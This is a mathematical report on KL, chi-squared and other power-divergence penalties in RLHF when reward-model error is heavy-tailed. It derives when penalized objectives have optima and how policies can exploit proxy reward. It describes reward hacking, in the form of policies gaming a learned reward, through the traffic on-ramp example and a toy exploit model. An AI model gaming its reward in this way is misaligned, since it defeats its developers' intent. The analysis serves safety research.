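# Chi-squared and other power-divergence penalties when reward error has a Pareto tail

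## The problem: a divergence penalty against heavy-tailed reward error

In reinforcement learning, a divergence penalty is a term in the training objective that grows as the policy moves away from its starting point. Its best-known use is in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers tune a language model on a reward that a second model has learned from human judgements. The learned reward always contains some error, and the penalty is meant to keep the tuned model where the reward is still roughly right. Most developers use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. An alternative is chi-squared divergence, which belongs to a wider family called the power divergences. These penalize large changes in probability far more heavily than KL does.

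The choice of divergence matters most when reward error has a heavy tail, meaning that enormous overestimates are rare but still frequent enough to matter. A KL penalty can then fail completely, and researchers have proposed using a chi-squared penalty instead.

### Proxy reward, true utility and error

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) writes the reward that training optimizes as U = V + X. U is the proxy reward, V is the true utility (what the designer wants), and X is the error. The equation by itself does not require X to be small or independent of V.

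*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) studies a simulated highway on which a few autonomous cars travel among human drivers. The designer wants short commutes, so V is the negative of the total commute time. Under ordinary human driving, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes, so average speed is a reasonable U. But autonomous cars trained on average speed block the on-ramps. Traffic already on the highway moves freely and the average rises, while the drivers behind the blockage do not move at all. With both scores on a common scale, X is modest for ordinary driving and very large for a blocked ramp.

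The base policy π0 is the starting distribution over outputs. In the traffic case it is human-like driving, and in RLHF it is the language model before tuning. Plain E and Var denote expectation and variance under π0. For a new policy π, the density ratio w(y) = π(y)/π0(y) is how many times as likely the output y is under π as under π0. Human drivers hardly ever stop indefinitely on an on-ramp, so w is very large for that behaviour once the cars have learned it.

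The density ratio w lets us write expectations under the new policy π as expectations under the base policy, so the expectation of V under π is E[wV]. The true gain is the rise in the expectation of V from the base policy to the new one, and the proxy gain is the same rise for U. The true gain is therefore E[(w − 1)V], which is the covariance of w and V under the base policy because E[w] = 1. Likewise, the proxy gain is the covariance of w and U, which is the sum of the covariance of w with V and the covariance of w with X. Training on U raises this sum regardless of how much each term contributes.

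A designer can use a divergence D as a penalty or as a budget. With a penalty of weight β, training maximizes the expectation of U under π minus β·D. With a budget of limit δ, training maximizes the expectation of U among policies with D ≤ δ. The distinction is less sharp in practice because some RLHF systems, as Kwa and colleagues note, adjust β during training to hold the KL divergence near a target. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the budget form and imposes the limit separately for each prompt.

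In terms of the density ratio w, the KL divergence is E[w log w] and the chi-squared divergence is E[(w − 1)²], the variance of w. Equivalently, KL is the average of log w under the new policy, and chi-squared is the average of w − 1 under the same policy. An output that has become a million times more likely therefore enters the first average as about 13.8 and the second as about a million. Laidlaw and colleagues make the same comparison in terms of log w. As it grows, the KL penalty rises linearly and the chi-squared penalty rises exponentially.

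### Tails and the moments they allow

How much that difference matters depends on how fast the probability of a large error falls as the error grows. X has a light right tail if Pr(X > t) stays below some decaying exponential at large t, as it does for normal variables and all bounded variables. Kwa and colleagues call the right tail heavy if e^(st)·Pr(X > t) goes to infinity as t grows for every positive s, which means that Pr(X > t) falls more slowly than any decaying exponential.

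The post *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* (2023), which later grew into the paper by Kwa and colleagues, illustrates a light tail with a normal variable. If the variable is at least four standard deviations above its mean, the chance that it is at least five above is below 1%. By comparison, if Pr(X > t) = t^(−3) for t ≥ 1, then an X that exceeds 4 also exceeds 5 with probability (4/5)³, or about 51%. For this variable, the probability of exceeding t + 1 after exceeding t approaches 1 as t grows.

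That second variable is a Pareto variable, and 3 is its tail index. A Pareto variable has Pr(X > t) = t^(−a) above some starting point, and a smaller a means a heavier tail. Regular variation extends this to tails that only approximately have this form. *Extreme proxies for causal identification* (2026) defines a variable as regularly varying with tail index a if Pr(X > t) = t^(−a)·L(t), where L is slowly varying, meaning that L(ct)/L(t) tends to 1 as t grows, for any fixed c > 0. A logarithm is slowly varying, but a power of t is not. The class includes the Pareto distribution and Student's t, whose tail index is its degrees of freedom.

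Some heavy-tailed distributions fall outside this class. The tails of the lognormal distribution, and of Weibull distributions with shape parameter below one, fall more slowly than any exponential but faster than any power of t, so all their moments are finite. This distinction matters throughout the report because controlling lognormal error with a polynomial penalty is a very different problem from controlling Pareto error.

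For a regularly varying tail with index a, the moment of order k is finite if k < a and infinite if k > a (*Spectral analysis of spatial-sign covariance matrices for heavy-tailed data with dependence*, 2025). At k = a, the slowly varying factor determines whether the moment is finite, and for the plain Pareto distribution it is infinite. For a Pareto variable X that starts at 1, integrating x^k against the density a·x^(−a−1) gives E[X^k] = a/(a − k) for k < a. The mean, the variance and the value with a one-in-a-million chance of being exceeded, 10^(6/a), are as follows.

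| Tail index a | Mean | Variance | Finite whole-number moments | One-in-a-million level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 3 | infinite | first | 10,000 |
| 2 | 2 | infinite | first | 1,000 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.75 | first and second | 100 |
| 5 | 1.25 | about 0.10 | first to fourth | about 16 |

The last column is the easiest way to picture the index. *Rate-Based Causal Discovery for Heavy-Tailed Models* (2026) gives the general result that the value a regularly varying quantity exceeds with probability 1/n grows like n^(1/a), up to a slowly varying factor. Searching a thousand times as many outputs therefore multiplies the largest error one can expect to find by about 100 when a = 1.5, and by about 4 when a = 5.

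An optimizer has access only to U, whose right tail matches that of X if X is regularly varying and both tails of V are negligible relative to the right tail of X. Under these conditions, the ratio of Pr(U > t) to Pr(X > t) tends to 1 as t grows, whether or not V and X are independent. For the upper bound, V + X can exceed t only if X exceeds (1 − ε)t or V exceeds εt. The second event has negligible probability relative to Pr(X > t), and regular variation makes the first about as likely as X > t when ε is small. A similar argument gives the lower bound. A Pareto error with index 1.5 therefore gives the proxy reward infinite variance, however well-behaved the true utility is.

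### What a heavy tail does to a KL penalty

Kwa and colleagues prove that the KL divergence gives no protection here. If the proxy reward has a heavy-tailed distribution with a finite mean under the base policy, then for any target mean reward and any KL budget above zero, some policy reaches the target within the budget. It does so by moving a tiny probability onto outputs with extreme reward and otherwise copying the base policy. If the true reward V is light-tailed, its expected gain over the base policy goes to zero as the KL divergence does.

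The proof does not require V and X to be independent. It applies to language models as well as abstract reward distributions, because appending a token to a text is deterministic and the reward depends only on the finished text. The condition on V matters because if the true utility is heavy-tailed, a small KL divergence no longer constrains its expectation.

Unlimited proxy reward with vanishing true gain is called catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure which becomes a target ceases to be a good measure. "Catastrophic" is a strong word for an outcome that is as good as the base policy's, since some policies, such as one that blocks the on-ramps, do worse than the base policy.

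In the penalty form, the theorem implies that the objective has no maximum. For any β, the expected proxy reward can increase without limit while the KL term stays below some small number. The theorem does not establish which policies training would find. Kwa and colleagues stress that low-KL policies are only one family of high-scoring policies. They think it more likely that the reward and the divergence would both grow without limit, in which case V might grow too.

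They use a toy model to argue for more pessimism about a fixed KL cap. In the model, a system can vary the quality of its ordinary responses, how often it exploits the reward, and how severe each exploit is. With the KL divergence at its cap, it can still raise the proxy reward by making the exploits more severe, if it offsets the added divergence by exploiting less often or letting quality slip. Once the proxy reward is large, lowering quality is the smallest sacrifice. They judge from these incentives, but do not prove, that the true gain is likely to be near zero.

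The open reward models that Kwa and colleagues measured looked light-tailed, but the researchers expect heavier tails from other sources of reward, such as trading profits. Any model with a finite context window has finitely many inputs and therefore a largest reward, so in practice "heavy-tailed" can only mean that a heavy-tailed distribution fits the reward well over the range it covers.

### Failure at a small budget and failure in the limit

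The KL theorem shows that the proxy reward can be unlimited even at a divergence budget of δ = 0.001. Tightening the budget further does not help, because KL divergence barely penalizes the change in the policy that does the damage.

*When is Goodhart catastrophic?* describes a failure that occurs in the limit of unlimited optimization and is not caused by the divergence. The post models optimization as conditioning: draw outputs from the base policy and keep only those with a score U ≥ t. When the utility V and the error X are independent and both light-tailed, an output with a very high score tends to have a fair amount of each. With heavy tails, nearly all of the score comes from one of the two. If the error has the heavier tail, expected utility first rises as t increases, then eventually falls back to its starting value. Kwa and colleagues prove this limit for independent V and X under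 two conditions. The error must be subexponential, which is slightly stronger than heavy-tailed and holds for every Pareto variable, and the tail of V must be lighter than that of X by more than a factor of t.

Conditioning on U ≥ t incurs a large penalty under any divergence. Let P = Pr(U ≥ t). The density ratio is 1/P for outputs that pass the threshold and zero for the rest, so the KL divergence is log(1/P) and the chi-squared divergence is 1/P − 1. If one output in a million passes, the KL divergence is 13.8 and the chi-squared divergence is 999,999. A fixed budget in either divergence therefore limits t to a finite value, and the decline appears only as the designer gradually raises the budget or lowers β.

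A divergence may therefore prevent the failure at small budgets, by guaranteeing that a tight budget permits only a small proxy gain, but not the failure in the limit, where the true gain returns to zero as the budget loosens. The claim that a penalty "prevents" catastrophic Goodhart is ambiguous unless we specify which of these failures the penalty rules out.

### The claim for chi-squared

Kwa has endorsed chi-squared as the better choice. In a comment on the 2023 post, written after the work of Laidlaw and colleagues appeared at ICLR 2025, he summarized their main theorem as "chi-squared divergence works where KL divergence doesn't". The theorem bounds the damage from optimizing a proxy that correlates with the true reward. But he expected the method to help only where the base policy is already capable, because a bound on chi-squared prevents the new policy from making any state exponentially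 likelier than the base policy does.

If the base policy produces some kind of output with probability q, a chi-squared budget of δ limits its probability under the new policy to q + √(δ·q(1 − q)), by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. With δ = 1, a one-in-a-million output can become at most about a one-in-a-thousand output, while a KL budget of 1 allows it a probability of about 9.5%. For a one-in-a-trillion output, the limits are about one in a million under chi-squared and still about 4% under KL. The two budgets are on different scales, but this does not affect how the limits shrink with q. The chi-squared limit applies equally to exploits and to brilliant answers, which is a drawback for a designer who hopes that training will draw out a very rare skill.

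Zhang and colleagues make a similar claim for a related family, the Rényi divergences of order above 1. They prove that capping the divergence at any fixed value keeps the proxy gain finite, and conclude that this prevents catastrophic Goodhart in the reward model. At order 2 the Rényi divergence is log(1 + χ²), where χ² is the chi-squared divergence, so capping one also caps the other.

Neither result covers the Pareto case in general. The theorem of Laidlaw and colleagues uses a correlation that exists only if the proxy reward has finite variance, which a Pareto error with a ≤ 2 rules out. Zhang and colleagues assume that the tail of the reward lies below 2·exp(−(t/K)^θ) for some positive K and θ. Weibull tails with shape parameter below one meet that condition, but lognormal tails and power laws of any index do not. Their bound also applies only to the proxy reward, and a finite gain in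 proxy reward can consist entirely of error.

The case that looks most dangerous for KL is also the one where chi-squared is least well supported. Suppose the error has a Pareto tail with index a, and the designer penalizes or caps a power divergence of order p, where p = 2 is chi-squared up to a factor of one half. For which a and p does the objective have an optimum, and is the true gain there positive, zero or negative?

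## How a power divergence reweights outputs

The density ratio w fully determines the new policy, so the effect of a penalty depends on which w maximizes the penalized objective. The best w is exponential in the proxy reward U under KL but grows only as a power of U under a power divergence, where the order p determines the exponent.

### The family and its names

The power divergence of order p is

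D_p = E[(w^p − pw + p − 1)/(p(p − 1))].

Belousov and Peters (2018) use the same definition in *f-Divergence constrained policy improvement* and call the order α. The function inside the expectation, written f_p(w) from here on, is zero at w = 1 and positive elsewhere. At p = 2 it is (w − 1)²/2, so D_2 is half the chi-squared divergence. As p approaches 1 it becomes w log w − w + 1, whose expectation is the KL divergence. Because E[w] = 1, D_p also equals (E[w^p] − 1)/(p(p − 1)), so for a given order it depends on the policy only through the moment E[w^p].

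The same moment appears under several names.

| Name | Expression | In terms of D_p |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha-divergence | (E[w^p] − 1)/(p(p − 1)) | D_p |
| Cressie–Read divergence | the same, usually indexed by p − 1 | D_p |
| Tsallis divergence | (E[w^p] − 1)/(p − 1) | p·D_p |
| Polynomial divergence | E[w^p] | 1 + p(p − 1)·D_p |
| Rényi divergence | log E[w^p]/(p − 1) | log(1 + p(p − 1)·D_p)/(p − 1) |

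The Tsallis and Rényi expressions follow *On Rényi and Tsallis entropies and divergences for exponential families* (2011), and *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (2012) confirms that the Rényi divergence also tends to KL as its order tends to 1. The name "polynomial divergence" comes from finance. In *Incorporating fat tails in financial models using entropic divergence measures*, Dey and Juneja (2012) look for the distribution closest to an existing market model that also agrees with an expert's view, such as a higher mean return. If the model is a Pareto distribution and closeness is measured by KL, no closest distribution exists, because distributions with the required higher mean can be arbitrarily close to the model. Dey and Juneja proposed the polynomial divergence as the remedy, and Kwa and colleagues later proved that KL has the same weakness in RLHF.

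For a fixed order above 1, every expression in the table increases with E[w^p], so a cap on one is a cap on all the others. The choice of expression matters more when the designer subtracts the divergence from the reward. Switching to the Tsallis or polynomial version only rescales β and adds a constant, but the logarithm in the Rényi version makes the penalty much weaker, as the following derivation (not taken from these papers) shows. Conditioning the base policy on U ≥ t, an event of probability P, gives E[w^p] = P^(1−p), so the Rényi divergence is log(1/P) at every order, the same as the KL divergence. If U is a Pareto variable that starts at 1 and has tail index a, this equals a·log t, while the expected proxy reward is at least t. The difference t − βa·log t grows without limit, so the reward minus a Rényi penalty has no maximum for any order, tail index or β. Zhang and colleagues avoid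 this problem by capping the Rényi divergence instead of subtracting it.

### Deriving the weights

The designer wants the w that maximizes E[wU] − β·D_p, subject to w ≥ 0 and E[w] = 1. A Lagrange multiplier λ for the second constraint lets us treat each output separately. For an output with reward U, we choose w to maximize

wU − λw − β·f_p(w).

The slope of f_p is (w^(p−1) − 1)/(p − 1). Setting the derivative of the whole expression to zero gives U − λ = β(w^(p−1) − 1)/(p − 1), and solving for w gives

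w = [1 + (p − 1)(U − λ)/β]₊^(1/(p−1)).

Here [x]₊ is x if x is positive and zero otherwise. Since w cannot be negative, the best choice is w = 0 when the quantity in the bracket is below zero, because the expression then decreases in w for all w ≥ 0. The multiplier λ is the value that makes the average of w equal to 1. Because f_p is convex, this w is optimal at each output. Averaging over outputs then shows that no other policy does better overall, provided the expectations are finite.

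Belousov and Peters derive the formula this way for a finite set of actions. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general version, in which w is the inverse of the slope function applied to (U − λ)/β. For KL, the slope is log w up to a constant, so w = exp((U − λ)/β), the familiar weight proportional to exp(U/β). The power formula has the same limit as p tends to 1, because [1 + (p − 1)z]^(1/(p−1)) tends to e^z.

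For chi-squared the formula is linear: w = [1 + (U − λ)/β]₊. If β is large enough that no output reaches zero weight, then λ = E[U] and

w = 1 + (U − E[U])/β.

Belousov and Peters show that this happens when β exceeds the gap between the average and lowest rewards. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) writes the chi-squared weight as the positive part of (U − λ)/β, which is the same formula with a different constant absorbed into λ.

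The same shape appears in reinforcement learning, where many algorithms add an entropy bonus to the reward to encourage exploration. According to *Perspectives on Tsallis Statistics for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), replacing the usual Shannon entropy with Tsallis entropy turns the exponential policy into a "q-exponential" one. The q-exponential is the bracketed power above, with index 2 − p. This index is also called q, but it is unrelated to the conjugate exponent q = p/(p − 1).

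A divergence budget leads to the same family of policies as a penalty. Factoring (p − 1)/β out of the bracket shows that w is proportional to (U − t)₊^(1/(p−1)), with the threshold t = λ − β/(p − 1). Zhang and colleagues prove that the optimum under a Rényi cap has this form, except when the cap is loose enough for the policy to put all its probability on the outputs with the highest reward. When the designer sets a budget instead of β, t is the value at which the policy exactly uses up the budget.

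### Growth at high reward

The exponent 1/(p − 1) equals q − 1, so at high reward w grows like U^(q−1). This growth is linear for chi-squared (p = q = 2) and quadratic at p = 1.5. At p = 3, w grows like U^(1/2), and at p = 1.1 it grows like U^10. When p is close to 1, the penalty therefore gives very little of the protection one might expect from polynomial growth.

| (U − λ)/β | KL | p = 1.5 | p = 2 (chi-squared) | p = 3 |
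|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.14 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.5 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.25 | 2 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 22,026 | 36 | 11 | 4.6 |
| 100 | 2.7 × 10^43 | 2,601 | 101 | 14.2 |

The four penalties give nearly the same weights at ordinary rewards but vastly different weights at extreme ones. However, the columns show only the shape of each weight, because λ depends on both the penalty and the distribution of U.

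Suppose U = 0 for all outputs except an exploit, which has U = 100 and a probability of one in a million under the base policy, and let β = 1. Under chi-squared, λ = E[U] = 0.0001, so the exploit's weight is about 101 and its new probability is about 0.01%. Its new probability is about 0.26% at p = 1.5 and about 0.0014% at p = 3. Under KL, the requirement that w average to 1 raises λ to about 86. The exploit's weight is then almost exactly a million, so the new policy produces practically nothing else.

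*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* describes a way to sample from the optimal policy without training. The method draws responses from the base policy, estimates λ from their rewards, and accepts each response with a probability proportional to its weight. The number of draws needed grows with the largest weight. For rewards between 0 and R_max, that weight is of order R_max/β under chi-squared and can be of order exp(R_max/β) under KL. If R_max/β = 20, this gives 20 under chi-squared and about 485 million under KL, before constants and logarithmic factors.

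### What the positive part removes

An output receives zero weight when U ≤ λ − β/(p − 1). Belousov and Peters trace this to the slope of f_p at w = 0, which is finite for every order above 1. The penalty therefore rises at only a finite rate as an output loses the last of its probability, and a sufficiently low reward outweighs that rise. Under KL, the slope goes to minus infinity as w goes to zero, so every output keeps some probability. For very large orders, Belousov and Peters find that the policy eliminates the worst actions and treats the remaining ones alike. *Perspectives on Tsallis Statistics for Artificial Intelligence* lists automatic pruning of bad actions among the reported benefits of Tsallis methods.

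Zhang and colleagues write that "the truncation limits the influence of extreme-reward tail events". This is imprecise, because the cut-off removes outputs with low rewards. The factor (U − t)₊ is zero for rewards below t and increases without limit above it, so the outputs with the highest rewards keep the largest weights. The exponent 1/(p − 1) limits their influence instead.

Two cases, derived here from the formulas above, separate the effect of the cut-off from that of the polynomial weight. First, let U be a Pareto variable that starts at 1 and has tail index 3, so that its mean is 1.5, and use chi-squared with β = 1. The optimal weight is then w = U − 0.5, which is never below 0.5, so the cut-off removes nothing. Even so, an output at the one-in-a-million level, U = 100, receives a weight of only 99.5. The second case adds a cut-off to KL, with w proportional to exp(U/β) above some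 threshold and zero below it. For the same Pareto variable, the average of this weight is infinite however high the threshold is, because an exponential outgrows any power, so truncation without a polynomial weight gives no protection.

The cut-off has a small, indirect effect on the weights of the highest-reward outputs. For chi-squared, the linear formula would assign negative probabilities to the worst outputs. Removing these outputs raises λ above E[U], which lowers every surviving weight by (λ − E[U])/β relative to the linear formula. The reduction is the same at every surviving reward, so the weights still grow linearly with reward.

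A designer who wants a ceiling on the reward must impose one separately. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) clips the learned reward to a fixed range before applying a chi-squared penalty, to stop very large scores from concentrating the policy. With the clipped reward, the optimum is unique and E[w²] is at most 1 + R/β, where R is the width of the range. This bound grows with R, so it becomes useless as the range widens.

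### A mixture of chi-squared and KL

The most prominent chi-squared method in language model training has no cut-off. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) modifies Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a model on human comparisons between responses, with no separate reward model. DPO must invert the formula for the optimal weights to express an output's reward in terms of its w. Pure chi-squared does not allow this, because all the removed outputs have w = 0 and their rewards cannot be recovered from it.

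Huang and colleagues therefore penalize the sum of D_2 and the KL divergence, and call the resulting method χPO. The function inside the expectation is (w − 1)²/2 + w log w, and its slope is w + log w. The optimal weight solves

w + log w = (U − λ)/β.

When w is large, the logarithm hardly matters and w is close to (U − λ)/β. When w is small, the logarithm dominates and w is close to exp((U − λ)/β), which is never zero. For example, w is about 95 if (U − λ)/β is 100, and about 0.007 if it is −5. Huang and colleagues prove that whenever (U − λ)/β is at least 1, w is between half that value and the full value. For rewards between 0 and R_max, the largest weight is at most of order 1 + R_max/β, compared with exp(R_max/β) for KL alone.

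The KL term in χPO removes the cut-off, yet w still grows linearly at high rewards. This is further evidence that the cut-off is not what restrains extreme rewards. Huang and colleagues also find that multiplying the KL term by any factor above 0 and up to 1 leaves their guarantees unchanged, since the term only has to keep w positive.

The constants in these penalties differ between papers. Wu and colleagues define the mixed penalty with (w − 1)² instead of (w − 1)²/2, so for the same β their weights grow about half as fast at high reward.

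### Orders below one

D_p is also defined for orders between 0 and 1. The best-known example is the Hellinger divergence, with p = 1/2 and f_p(w) = 2(√w − 1)². These orders give a far weaker penalty than KL because, as w grows, the slope of f_p approaches a limit of 1/(1 − p), which is 2 for Hellinger. Under KL the slope keeps rising like log w, and for orders above 1 it rises like a power of w. For orders below 1, adding a little probability to an output therefore raises the penalty by at most β/(1 − p) per unit of probability, no matter how rare the output was under the base policy.

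The formula for the weights fails as a result. Belousov and Peters note that it requires (U − λ)/β to stay below 1/(1 − p). As this ratio approaches that limit, w goes to infinity. If U has no upper bound, no value of λ satisfies the requirement for every output.

A direct derivation shows that this failure is real and not just a defect of the formula. For p between 0 and 1, D_p = (1 − E[w^p])/(p(1 − p)), so D_p cannot exceed 1/(p(1 − p)) for any policy. For Hellinger the ceiling is 4. Suppose a policy draws from the outputs with U ≥ t with probability m, and otherwise follows the base policy. Because the divergence is convex, it is at most m/(p(1 − p)), while the proxy gain is at least m(t − E[U]). If m is fixed and t increases, the gain grows without limit while the divergence stays bounded. Neither penalizing the divergence nor capping it prevents this, and the only assumption about the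 tail of U is that U is unbounded above.

Even a normally distributed reward is therefore unsafe. If U is standard normal, m = 0.01 and t = 100, the proxy gain is about 1 and the Hellinger divergence is at most 0.04, while the KL divergence of the same policy is about 50.

Other common divergences have the same defect. In Wu and colleagues' list, the slope never exceeds log 2 for the Jensen–Shannon divergence, or zero for E[−log w], the order-0 member of the power family. (Wu and colleagues call this last divergence forward KL, while Belousov and Peters call it reverse KL.) Wu and colleagues' guarantees can cover both divergences because the guarantees assume that the true reward lies between 0 and 1.

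## When an optimum exists: moments and tail indices

The weight formula for a power divergence gives the best policy only if the expectations in the objective are finite, and a heavy-tailed proxy reward U can make them infinite. Let U₊ = max(U, 0), and let q = p/(p − 1) be the conjugate exponent of the order p, so that q = 2 for chi-squared. The penalized objective has a maximum for every penalty weight β if the moment E[U₊^q] is finite, and has no upper bound for any β if it is infinite.

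The reader can check the following proof, which uses Hölder's inequality in one direction and convex duality in the other. It assumes that U has a finite mean under the base policy.

### Why the q-th moment decides

Hölder's inequality bounds the expectation of a product by moments of the two factors. For w and U₊ it gives

E[wU] ≤ E[wU₊] ≤ (E[w^p])^(1/p) · (E[U₊^q])^(1/q).

If E[U₊^q] is finite, the expected proxy reward grows at most like the p-th root of E[w^p], while the penalty β·D_p grows in proportion to E[w^p]. The penalty therefore eventually exceeds the reward, so the objective is bounded above. The weights given by the formula attain the maximum. At high reward, w grows like U^(q−1), so w^p grows like U^((q−1)p) = U^q, and the finite q-th moment makes both the expected reward and the divergence finite.

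The same inequality applies to a budget D_p ≤ δ, which implies E[w^p] ≤ 1 + p(p − 1)δ. Chi-squared has a sharper bound, because the proxy gain is the covariance of w and U and so is at most √(χ²·Var(U)). A chi-squared budget of 0.01 therefore limits the gain to a tenth of a standard deviation of U. A tight chi-squared budget keeps the proxy gain small, which a KL budget cannot guarantee under a heavy tail. The same is true of other orders when E[U₊^q] is finite, because a D_p near zero forces w close to 1 in the p-th mean.

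For the other direction, take any number λ. Because E[w] = 1, every policy satisfies

E[wU] − β·D_p = λ + E[w(U − λ) − β·f_p(w)].

At each output, the weight formula maximizes the expression inside the last expectation. Substituting that maximum gives an upper bound on the objective:

B(λ) = λ + (β/p)·E([1 + (p − 1)(U − λ)/β]₊^q − 1).

B(λ) is finite exactly when E[U₊^q] is finite. If λ also makes the weights average to 1, the policy attains the bound. For the chi-squared penalty, when no output's weight is cut off at zero, the best value is E[U] + Var(U)/(2β).

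An infinite upper bound does not prove that the objective is unbounded, so the proof also needs a version of the problem with the reward capped at n. The cap can only lower the best value. The capped problem has an optimum with some multiplier λₙ, and λₙ cannot fall as n grows, because higher rewards require a larger λ to keep the average weight at 1. If the best values of the capped problems stayed below some constant C, λₙ could not exceed C + β/p, because the second term of B is never less than −β/p. That term decreases in λ, so it would be at least as large as its value at λ = C + β/p. But if E[U₊^q] is infinite, this value goes to infinity with n, which contradicts the bound C.

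Suppose the reward has a Pareto distribution starting at 1, and the penalty is chi-squared with β = 10. If the tail index is 1.5, the best penalized value grows with the cap we put on the reward, from about 22 at a cap of ten thousand to 202 at a million and 2,002 at a hundred million. If the tail index is 3, the best penalized value never exceeds 1.54, however high the cap.

When the q-th moment is infinite, the best proxy reward under a power-divergence budget δ is also infinite for every δ > 0, including δ = 0.001. The best proxy reward is a concave function of the budget, because mixing two policies averages their rewards and gives a divergence no larger than the average of theirs. If this function were finite at one positive budget, it would lie below some straight line, and any β above the slope of that line would give the penalized objective an upper bound. This is impossible, because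 an infinite q-th moment makes the penalized objective unbounded for every β.

Under a power divergence, whether an optimum exists does not depend on β, so a designer who finds that none exists has to change the order of the divergence rather than raise β. Under a KL penalty, existence can depend on β because the corresponding bound contains E[exp(U/β)]. For example, if Pr(U > t) = e^(−t), a KL penalty has an optimum for β above 1 and none for β below 1.

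### Which orders suffice for which tails

For a regularly varying reward with tail index a, the moment condition is a > q, or equivalently p > a/(a − 1), apart from the boundary case a = q.

| Tail index a of U | Orders with an optimum | Chi-squared (p = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | p above 1.11 | has an optimum |
| 4 | p above 4/3 | has an optimum |
| 3 | p above 1.5 | has an optimum |
| 2 (plain Pareto) | p above 2 | no optimum |
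| 1.5 | p above 3 | no optimum |
| 1.1 | p above 11 | no optimum |
| 1 or less, infinite mean | none | no optimum |

In the last row the base policy already has an infinite expected reward, so no divergence can help. KL corresponds to p → 1, where q goes to infinity, and it fails at every tail index.

The tail index in the table is that of the proxy reward, which equals the index of the error X if the tails of the true utility V are negligible by comparison. Only the right tail affects whether an optimum exists, so large underestimates of an output's value, however frequent, cannot prevent one.

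The condition also limits how steeply the policy may favour high rewards. The exponent q − 1 of the optimal weight must be less than a − 1 (or, in some boundary cases, equal to it). The weight must therefore grow more slowly than U² when a = 3, and more slowly than U^0.1 when a = 1.1. In the second case, the policy hardly distinguishes a very good output from a merely good one. A high order thus makes the policy less selective among outputs whose high scores are genuine.

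When a = q exactly, the q-th moment is finite if and only if the integral of L(t)/t converges at infinity, where L is the slowly varying factor in Pr(U > t) = t^(−q)·L(t). The plain Pareto distribution has a constant L, so its q-th moment is infinite, but it diverges slowly. Rewards up to T contribute q·log T, which for chi-squared is about 28 at T = one million. If instead Pr(U > t) = (e/t)^q/(log t)² for t ≥ e, then E[U^q] = (1 + q)e^q, which is about 22 for chi-squared, and an optimum exists. Dividing by log t rather than (log t)² would leave the moment infinite, because the integral of 1/(t log t) diverges.

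When the tail index a is between q − 1 and q, the weight formula gives a valid policy that is not an optimum. The weights define a probability distribution whenever E[U₊^(q−1)] is finite, which holds for a above q − 1. For example, with chi-squared, β = 4, and a Pareto reward with a = 1.5 and mean 3, the formula gives w = (U + 1)/4. This averages to 1 and assigns a weight of 0.5 to the lowest reward and 25 to a reward of 99. It multiplies the density by roughly U/4 in the tail, so the reward has tail index 0.5 under the new policy. The mean reward and E[w²] are then both infinite, so the objective is infinity minus infinity, which is undefined.

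A designer who estimated λ from sampled rewards would not see the failure, because the estimate converges as long as E[U] is finite. But when a < q − 1, the failure is visible because the average weight is infinite for every λ.

### Earlier results on robust risk

The same moment condition appears in work on finance and insurance. A risk manager starts from a reference model of losses that may be wrong and considers alternative models within some divergence of it. If the base policy is the reference model and the proxy reward is the loss, the largest expected loss among these models is the highest expected proxy reward within a divergence budget.

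Dey and Juneja minimize the polynomial divergence for a fixed target mean, with orders p = 1 + 1/n for whole numbers n, so that q = n + 1. They prove that a solution exists if the (n + 1)-th moment is finite, which is the requirement derived above, and the target mean lies in a certain range. The range restriction arises because they make the weights proportional to (1 + λU/n)^n without taking the positive part of the base. For a non-negative U with no upper bound, λ cannot be negative, and as λ grows the weights approach a multiple of U^n. Their method therefore cannot raise the mean by more than a factor of E[U^(n+1)]/(E[U]·E[U^n]).

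For a lognormal variable whose logarithm has variance σ², they find that this factor is e^(nσ²), so a chi-squared solution with σ = 1 can raise the mean by a factor of up to 2.7. Their Pareto example needs a correction. They use a variable U that starts at zero, with Pr(U > u) = (1 + u)^(−a). In the present notation, the largest factor they print is (a − q + 1)(a − 1)/((a − q)a), which is the value for 1 + U. The value for U itself is

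q(a − 1)/(a − q).

The chi-squared case is easy to check from E[U] = 1/(a − 1) and E[U²] = 2/((a − 1)(a − 2)). For a = 3 the printed formula gives a factor of 4/3, but the correct factor is 4. Since E[U] = 0.5, the weights without a positive part can reach any mean from 0.5 up to but not including 2.

Restoring the positive part removes the upper limit. With a = 3 and weights proportional to (U − t)₊ for a threshold t ≥ 0, the new mean is 2 + 3t, so any target of 2 or more can be reached by choosing t. A target of 5, ten times the original mean, needs t = 1. The resulting policy discards seven-eighths of the base policy's outputs and has a chi-squared divergence of 31. Dey and Juneja propose a least-squares compromise for targets outside their range, but the cut-off makes it unnecessary here, and the moment condition is the only remaining obstacle.

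Kruse, Schneider and Schweizer (2015), in *What's in a ball?*, study the largest expected loss by asking which tails a divergence ball contains. The ball is the set of all distributions within a given divergence of the reference model, and its radius does not affect the answer. If some distribution with a heavier tail lies at a finite divergence from the reference, then mixing it with the reference gives distributions that have essentially the same tail and lie arbitrarily close to the reference. For example, a policy that follows the heavy-tailed distribution with probability 0.001 and the base policy otherwise has at most a thousandth of the heavy-tailed distribution's divergence from the base policy.

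Let f be the reference density. An alternative with finite entropy has finite KL divergence from the reference exactly when the average of −log f under the alternative is finite. If the reference is exponential, −log f is linear, so the alternative needs a finite mean; if the reference is normal, it needs a finite second moment. For a power law, −log f grows only logarithmically, and many distributions with an infinite mean have a finite average logarithm. Every KL ball around a Pareto reward therefore contains policies with infinite expected reward.

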